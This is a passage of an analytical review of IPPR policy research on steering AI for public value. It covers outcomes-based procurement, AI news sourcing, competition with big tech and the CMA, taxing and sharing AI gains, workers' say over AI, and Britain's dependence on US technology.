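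They also wanted the government to break its missions down into problems that a business could work on, and to link grants and loans to them. Because innovators need customers as well as grants, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan put particular weight on outcomes-based procurement. A public body normally specifies what it wants to buy, but under this approach it specifies the result and lets suppliers decide how to achieve it. Finnish municipalities, for example, set energy performance targets for new public buildings instead of commissioning a conventional design. Governments did something similar with Covid-19 vaccines, promising to buy them if they reached a minimum efficacy, typically about 50 per cent, and won regulatory approval. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan suggested starting with a few large contracts a year and a central fund to reduce the risk to departments.

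This partly answers a weakness in the 2023 proposals, which gave officials no way to tell whether a subsidised product had helped anyone. But some results are much harder to measure than a building's energy use. Suppose the NHS pays a company to keep 1,000 patients out of hospital, and their admissions fall from 500 one year to 350 the next. If the company chose patients who had just had an unusually bad year, many would have improved anyway. If admissions in a similar group without the service fell from 500 to 400, the company prevented only 50 admissions. A fair contract would need a comparison group, and for something like childhood obesity it might have to run for many years.

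### AI directionism

Jung developed the idea further with Roa Powell in *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Powell and Jung, April 2026), where they called it "AI directionism". They defined this as the view that governments should pay as much attention to shaping AI for public value as to growing the AI sector. They accepted that Europe needs to grow its AI sector, but thought the pursuit of growth had crowded out other aims. In 2025 the British government had committed £2 billion to computing and delayed its promised AI bill, while the EU had moved to ease its AI Act.

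Their programme has four policy areas. Two are curbing the power of large technology companies and sharing the gains from AI. The other two develop the 2025 proposals.

To steer AI towards valuable uses, Powell and Jung proposed placing engineers in schools, hospitals and councils to find out with staff where AI helps, before government makes large commitments. They again called for outcomes-based procurement, this time run by a central team. They also wanted regulation to create markets, as Britain's zero emission vehicle mandate does by requiring a rising share of new cars to be zero emission. For example, government could require independent audits of high-risk AI products, or require a rising share of data centres to use AI to move their electricity demand away from peak hours. The data centre proposal fits poorly with the others because it prescribes a technology, rather than requiring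 data centres to cut their peak demand and letting them choose how.

The other area is preparing sectors to use AI well. Powell and Jung warned that adding AI to health services that already fail to reach disadvantaged people will widen the gap, so government may first have to build up community health services. They also wanted clear liability standards, arguing that schools and hospitals will hesitate to use AI if they don't know who is responsible for its mistakes. AI agents make this more pressing because there is no standard way to keep an auditable record of what an agent did.

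### News as a worked case

Powell and Jung had applied this thinking to journalism in IPPR's *AI's got news for you*, published in January 2026. They noted that a quarter of people were using AI to look for information every week. They used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 100 news queries, put the queries to four AI tools in October and November 2025, and analysed more than 2,500 links in the answers.

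The tools relied on very different sources. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58 per cent of its answers and never cited the BBC. Google's Gemini did not cite the BBC either, but Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited it in about half of the 61 cases where a summary appeared. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands led by BBC*, reported that, on average, 34 per cent of a tool's links to journalism went to the outlet it linked to most.

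IPPR's headline was that ChatGPT drew more on GB News and Marie Claire than on the BBC. This is true, but mainly because the BBC blocks AI companies from collecting its content and OpenAI appears to respect that. The Guardian's licensing deal with OpenAI may help explain its prominence on ChatGPT, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Guardian was also the top source on Gemini. The experiment was small, and Powell and Jung noted that a tool's sources can change overnight. The experiment is good evidence that AI companies' choices and contracts affect which outlets people see, but it did not measure whether the answers were accurate.

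The recommendations follow the directionist pattern. AI companies would have to pay for news through collective licences open to many publishers, and label their answers to show where the information came from. Public money would support an AI news service led by the BBC. OpenAI responded that its products already highlight and link to their sources, according to Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says*. That week the CMA proposed letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews, but said it would wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for their content. Hockley (2026), in *BBC, FT and others unite to tackle ‘urgent questions’ raised by AI*, reported that the BBC, the Financial Times and other news organisations formed a coalition in March to set up licensing frameworks themselves.

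Health was supposed to be the programme's next case. In April 2026 Powell and Jung listed *AI and health creation*, by Jung, S. Rees and Powell, as forthcoming that year, but a search in early December did not find it. They had previewed its argument that technology executives promise cures and AI firms work on diagnosis and treatment, while health workers struggle most with community care and keeping people well. Without the full study, the evidence for health, the programme's preferred example, is still mainly the count of 200 firms.

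### Whether governments can choose well

The obvious objection is that governments are bad at choosing technologies. Officials know less than companies about what will work, and they may find it hard to abandon a failing project or resist lobbying. Jung cited the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI companies to build as fast as they can, provided they are not allowed to capture their regulators. Jung agreed that markets should decide in many areas, but not in public health, where he thought they were underfunding prevention.

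He answers more generally that under a mission the government chooses the problem and companies choose the technology. Australia's science agency, for example, set a goal of reducing the impact of drought by 30 per cent by 2030, then divided it into narrower tasks such as innovation on farms. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also point to offshore wind, whose costs fell by more than 60 per cent between 2010 and 2021 after European governments guaranteed its prices. They would begin in areas such as health, where goals are clearest, and would leave some research funding outside the missions.

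This is a reasonable answer to the charge of picking winners, but it still requires competent officials to define the problem, judge bids and stop what fails. IPPR itself reports that Innovate UK, the agency that funds business innovation, had no overall picture of how its grants related to the government's goals, and that earlier programmes had often ended before anyone could learn from them. Most of IPPR's examples are successes whose results were easy to verify, such as a moon landing, the price of electricity or the efficacy of a vaccine. The results of prevention are harder to verify, and they take longer to appear than most governments last. One of IPPR's illustrative health targets runs to 2035, and Britain has already changed prime minister since Labour set its missions.

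Powell and Jung replied that missions can start with small teams that experiment and learn, and that Britain already has some of the pieces. The government's AI Exemplars programme was testing AI in health, education and justice. The Ministry of Justice had begun placing engineers in frontline teams in 2025, and in January 2026 ministers announced AI tutoring tools that could reach 450,000 disadvantaged pupils. Powell and Jung welcomed such schemes but thought many too modest, citing one that converted text to British spelling. Outcomes-based procurement was still at the pilot stage a year after IPPR called for it. These schemes predated the April 2026 report, so they cannot be a response to it. In July NHS England published a plan to roll out AI tools, according to the Health Foundation's *Putting people at the heart of technology-enabled care*.

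## Market power, workers' bargaining power and dependence on US technology, 2026

In their April 2026 report on AI directionism, Powell and Jung argued that governments would struggle to direct AI while a few technology companies held so much power. IPPR then published reports on workers' rights in May, competition in August and Britain's dependence on American technology in November. Jung co-wrote only the last of these, but he had been writing about market power since before the AI programme began.

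### Company profits and inflation

In June 2022, with inflation heading for 10 per cent, Jung and Chris Hayes of Common Wealth, a think tank that works on ownership, asked whether powerful companies were making it worse. *Prices and profits after the pandemic* (Hayes and Jung 2022) compared the recent profits of 308 large UK-listed companies with their average for 2017 to 2019. By the end of 2021 total profits were 34 per cent higher, and 25 companies accounted for 90 per cent of the increase. Profit margins had held steady or risen at about half of the companies and fallen at the rest.

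The six largest increases were all at mining or energy companies, led by Rio Tinto with £12.9 billion. That points to shortages more than to weak competition, because a shortage raises the world price of iron ore or oil even if no seller has power over it. Hayes and Jung also distinguished between "windfall profits", which come from sudden price rises, and "excess profits", which come from market power. They acknowledged that the two are hard to separate and called the paper a first step.

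In December 2023 Jung and Hayes repeated the exercise with 1,350 companies in five countries. Profits at the end of 2022 were between 28 and 74 per cent higher than three years earlier, according to IPPR's press release. In Common Wealth's *Inflation, Profits and Market Power*, they argued that market power had made inflation peak higher and last longer, though it had not caused the original shock. They thought this could be true even where margins had not risen, because margins would have fallen if owners and workers had shared the loss equally. They therefore took stable margins as a sign of pricing power.

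Stable margins are weak evidence for this. Suppose a company spends £90 to make something it sells for £100, and its costs rise by 10 per cent to £99. If it keeps its 10 per cent margin, it charges £110. If it passes on only the extra cost, as competing companies tend to do when they all face the same increase, it charges £109. Pricing power then explains at most £1 of the £10 rise, and after 10 per cent inflation the company's £11 profit buys no more than the old £10 did. The argument is stronger for the companies that raised their margins.

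Hayes and Jung had also cited CMA evidence that markups, the gap between prices and costs, had grown by 75 per cent in two decades. In *The State of UK Competition Report 2024* (2024), the CMA put the rise at around 10 per cent over 25 years. Much of the discrepancy may come from different definitions of a markup. If prices rise from 20 to 35 per cent above cost, the gap grows by 75 per cent, but the ratio of price to cost grows by only 12.5 per cent. The smaller figure better indicates how much customers might be losing.

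Competition authorities have traditionally investigated one case at a time, after the harm has happened. Jung and Hayes backed a bill, then before Parliament, that would let the CMA set rules for dominant digital companies in advance. The bill became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which is now the main tool IPPR wants government to use against concentrated power in AI. IPPR's *Fair play* (Dibb and Valletti, 2025) makes a wider case for tough competition policy.

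### From chips to the products people use

Powell and Jung traced power through the AI supply chain. Nvidia has about 80 per cent of the market for the specialised chips that run AI, and three cloud companies rent out most of the computing power these chips provide. These companies also sell their own AI products. A British start-up may therefore rent its computers from a competitor that also owns the search engine or office software through which customers would find it.

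Powell and Jung based their claim about higher prices on the CMA's finding that concentration in cloud computing was leading to higher costs, less choice and worse service for British businesses. Their main example of control over what reaches the public was Google, whose AI summaries have cut traffic to news publishers. They acknowledged that nobody yet knows how concentrated AI markets will become. Powell noted that the revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $30 billion in little more than a year, which suggests that new companies can still succeed. But Anthropic did this with money and computing from Amazon and Google, so its growth hardly shows that a newcomer can do without them.

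Powell and Jung wanted competition authorities to use their existing powers faster. Under the 2024 Act, the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" and impose conduct requirements on it, such as fair terms for publishers. They also wanted European governments to coordinate, arguing that no technology company could afford to leave the whole European market. That is probably true, but companies can respond in milder ways. In 2024 Apple withheld several new features from EU users, citing the EU's Digital Markets Act. A cloud company can build its next data centre elsewhere.

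Their other remedy was to support alternatives to the largest models, including open-source AI, which anyone can modify and run, small models that work on a phone or laptop, and specialised models for science. They cited an estimate by the consultancy Public First that adopting open-source AI could be worth £40 billion to Britain over a decade. A hospital that runs an open model no longer depends on one AI company's prices or permission. But it still needs chips, and if the model is large it will probably rent them from the same cloud providers. Open models therefore reduce concentration mainly in one part of the supply chain. Small models reduce dependence further when they run on a user's own device, because they don't need rented chips.

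### What 417 businesses said

In August 2026 Powell took up the competition argument in IPPR's *Bottleneck Britain*, which she wrote alone. The polling company Opinium surveyed 417 businesses online between 26 June and 3 July, using questions IPPR had designed. It excluded sole traders and included only businesses that relied significantly on large platforms or digital infrastructure, for example to find customers or store data.

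IPPR's *Big tech market power holds us back* (2026) gave the main results:

| Finding | Share of firms surveyed |
|---|---|
| Worried that large technology companies use their dominance to limit competition | 79% |
| Would find it costly, disruptive or impossible to leave their main technology provider | 68% |
| Could operate normally for only a matter of days without that provider | about 50% |
| Had decided not to offer a product in the past two years because a large technology company dominated the market | over a third |
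| Could cut prices or improve products if government adopted a proposed competition measure (average of three measures) | 72% |

The firms ranked the power of technology giants as the second-biggest barrier to their growth, above difficulty in raising money or finding skilled staff. IPPR attributed this view to "UK businesses" in its headline, but the survey covered only businesses that depend on these companies. A builder or café owner who uses little technology might well put finance or staff first.

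Within that group, the answers about switching are the most useful, because managers know how hard it would be to move their own systems. They are evidence of dependence, though a firm can also be reluctant to leave a provider because the product is good. The shelved products are more worrying, since customers never see what they have missed, but the survey cannot show whether those products would have succeeded. The 72 per cent figure is the weakest evidence, because it relies on firms' predictions of how they would benefit from rules restraining their own suppliers, and they have every reason to be optimistic.

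Powell concluded that the law was adequate and that the problem was senior politicians' lack of support for it. She wanted ministers to send the CMA a new strategic steer, the document setting out the economic aims it should consider. The new steer would put making room for competitors ahead of attracting investment from dominant companies. The News Media Association, whose publisher members stand to gain from tougher rules on Google, welcomed the report, according to InPublishing's *NMA responds to new IPPR report*.

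### Competition or investment

Powell and Jung thought the government had weakened the CMA. The government's 2025 steer to the CMA emphasised investment, and it had replaced the CMA's chair with a former Amazon executive. The chair of the CMA's cloud inquiry had also resigned, complaining of slow progress.

At an event on Powell's report that September, Will Hayter, who runs the CMA's new digital regime, welcomed the report but disagreed with parts of it. Hayter (2026), in *On track*, pointed out that the steer asks the CMA to be swift and independent as well as proportionate, and said that being proportionate did not mean being timid. He added that the former chair of the cloud inquiry had called the CMA's overall approach to cloud "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". The government responded that it backed the CMA to use its tools as robustly as the CMA thought necessary.

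Hayter could also point to results. The CMA had three conduct requirements in force on Google's search business, including one for publishers since June. Apple and Google had made commitments on their app stores, and Amazon and Microsoft had made some changes to help customers use several clouds at once. The cloud changes were voluntary, however, and cloud was where IPPR most wanted faster action. Later in September the CMA (2026) strengthened its plans for a screen where users choose their search service. Qualifying AI assistants could appear alongside search engines on Android phones and in the Chrome browser, according to Business Quarter's *CMA widens Google search choice proposals* (2026). The CMA had planned choice screens since summer 2025, so IPPR cannot take credit for them.

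The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The CMA posted the outcome of its consultation on 2 December. Designation alone would not change how Microsoft licenses its software, because the CMA would still have to impose specific requirements.

Before the Act passed, CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, argued in *DMCC Economic Impact* (2024) that without enough safeguards the regime could make Britain less attractive to investors, worsen services and put smaller businesses at a disadvantage. CCIA has an obvious interest, but the conflict it described between regulation and investment is real. Ministers want American companies to build data centres in Britain, and those companies can weigh the CMA's decisions when they choose where to build.

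IPPR responds that easier entry for British firms would be worth more than this investment. That may be right in the long run, but the survey can't show it because it had no question on how much investment the rules might deter. The trade-off probably also varies by rule. Making it cheaper to move data between clouds would reduce a provider's revenue somewhat but give it little reason to avoid building in Britain, where its customers would still want fast local computing. Limits on the prices or products of a new AI service could deter more investment.

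### Taxing and owning the gains

Even competitive markets might leave company owners with most of the gains from AI. In January 2025, Jung sounded hopeful about government policy, saying that ministers had understood the need to steer AI towards growth without mass job losses. By April 2026, he was warning in a statement of "more inequality, more concentrated power, and benefits that never reach most people" (IPPR, 2026).

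Powell and Jung's first proposal was to stop the tax system from favouring automation, an idea they carried over from the job-centric industrial strategy of 2024. They noted that many countries had increased tax breaks on software. In Britain, a large employer can deduct £30,000 from its taxable profit whether it spends the money on software or a salary, but at the rates that took effect in April 2025, it must also pay £3,750 in employer's National Insurance, a payroll tax, on the salary.

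Removing that difference would be fairly simple. Powell and Jung also wanted to reward firms for making workers more productive instead of automating their roles, which is harder to do through tax. A law firm could use the same contract-reading software to take on more clients with ten lawyers or to serve its existing clients with eight, and the tax office would see the same invoice for the software in both cases. It could check whether the firm's workforce had shrunk, but firms also cut staff when they lose customers, so a tax on staff cuts would hurt firms already in trouble. Powell and Jung suggested heavier taxes on income from capital in the longer term.

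Britain may struggle to tax the largest gains from AI. Powell pointed out that the biggest AI companies are mostly outside the British tax base, while the financial and professional services that provide much of Britain's tax revenue are among the sectors most exposed to AI. She wanted government to prepare different taxes for different outcomes. It could tax AI developers directly if they took most of the profit, or raise corporation tax if the gains went to every company that used AI. Taxing developers directly would need international agreement, since Britain already finds it hard to tax large technology companies.

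A sovereign AI fund avoids some of this difficulty, because the state can own shares in a foreign company that it cannot easily tax. Britain's existing Sovereign AI Fund invests in domestic firms. Powell and Jung wanted the public to receive part of its returns, for example as dividends or as support for people whose jobs AI displaces. The amounts would be small at present. Powell put the government's investment in sovereign AI at £500 million. If a fund of that size tripled in value, the £1 billion gain would be less than £15 per person in Britain.

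The fund's aims also conflict. Powell and Jung recommended public shareholdings partly as insurance, since nobody knows which companies will profit most from AI. That requires small stakes in a wide range of companies, including American developers and chip makers. But they also wanted the fund to help British companies grow and to support socially useful products. A fund that does this will hold many companies that may add little to its returns, and it may miss those that profit most.

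### Workers' say and preparing for a shock

Joseph Evans argued in IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* (May 2026), which Jung did not co-write, that the effects of AI depend partly on whether workers can influence how their employer uses it. IPPR reported that half of the workers surveyed for the paper said they had no say in such decisions, and one in five said AI was making their job worse. Some described systems that set their schedules and monitored their output.

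Evans proposed legally requiring employers to tell workers when they use AI, and to consult or even negotiate with them before introducing it. The proposals would also give unions new bargaining rights and workers seats on company boards. The Trades Union Congress supported the report's general aim of having workers help design and govern AI.

Consultation can improve how an employer uses AI on its current staff, but it helps people who have not yet been hired less. The best British evidence so far suggests that AI has mainly reduced junior employment, and companies can cut junior jobs by not replacing people who leave. Existing staff might accept fewer trainees in return for keeping their own jobs.

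The other half of Evans's plan could reach more of these people, because its benefits would follow workers from job to job. A "worker support levy" would finance a shared fund, and each worker would have a digital wallet to pay for training, legal help, or membership of a union or another accredited organisation. A levy on each employee would make people more expensive to employ, the opposite of what Powell and Jung wanted from tax reform, but a levy on profits would avoid that.

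In April 2026 Jung and Powell listed a paper by Jung on preparing for job losses, *A pandemic preparedness approach to AI labour market disruption*, as forthcoming that year. By 3 December it had not appeared among the latest publications on IPPR's page about him. Powell had meanwhile argued for planning ahead. In Powell's view, government cannot justify large spending before job losses arrive, but if it waits for clear data, it may have no plan ready when millions of people need help.

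Better monitoring would shorten that delay. In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) reported on a Brussels workshop that chose four signals to watch: junior vacancies, AI use by occupation, changes in how firms organise themselves, and workers' share of national income. They wanted the EU to copy Britain's AI Economics Institute, which could already do some of this work in Britain. They also noted that AI companies hold the most reliable data on who uses their products, and argued that the law should give researchers access to it.

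### Dependence on the United States

In *Locked in*, published by IPPR on 11 November 2026, Powell, Nayana Prakash and Jung noted that the United States had restricted access to the most advanced AI and had asked developers to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers. They thought it realistic that Britain could lose access to critical systems or be unable to regulate AI on its own terms.

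They described two camps in the British debate. One holds that Britain cannot compete, so it should accept dependence and negotiate the best access it can get. The other wants Britain to rely on other countries as well as the United States, and to build technology that others depend on. The second camp hopes for a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that other countries need and cannot easily replace. The Netherlands has one in ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

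Powell, Prakash and Jung concluded that Britain was unlikely to control a chokepoint alone, even with ambitious reforms. They accepted that it would keep depending on American frontier models, but wanted it to pool its strengths with other "middle powers", countries that have substantial capabilities but cannot match the United States or China. Together these countries might become indispensable. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) presented a similar view in September, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help lead such cooperation.

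A coalition of this kind has leverage only if its members are prepared to withhold something together, but each could do better by making a separate deal with Washington. Even a very strong position is hard to use. The Dutch company ASML controls a chokepoint in chipmaking, yet the Dutch government restricted its sales to China under American pressure. Pooling may work better for things that members can share without threatening anyone, such as computing, research staff and safety testing.

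It would also take years, but about half of the firms in Powell's August survey could operate normally for only days without their main provider. Competition policy doesn't fully solve this either, because a business that moves from Microsoft's cloud to Google's still depends on an American company. Hayter argued that a wider choice of suppliers makes the economy more resilient. That is true if one company fails or raises its prices, but much less so if the American government restricts them all.

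In *Sovereignty by design*, a report for the think tank Re:State, Feeney (2026) offered a narrower approach that suits this danger better. Feeney noted that "digital sovereignty" has no agreed definition and proposed security and privacy requirements based on how sensitive each system is. The government might then require a tested British backup for hospital records but not for a council's events calendar. This would protect essential services sooner than a coalition could, but it would not give Britain a share of AI profits or more influence over how companies develop the technology.

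Some part of government would have to carry out any of these plans. Andy Burnham abolished the technology department after becoming prime minister, and ministers admitted in September that parts of it had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).
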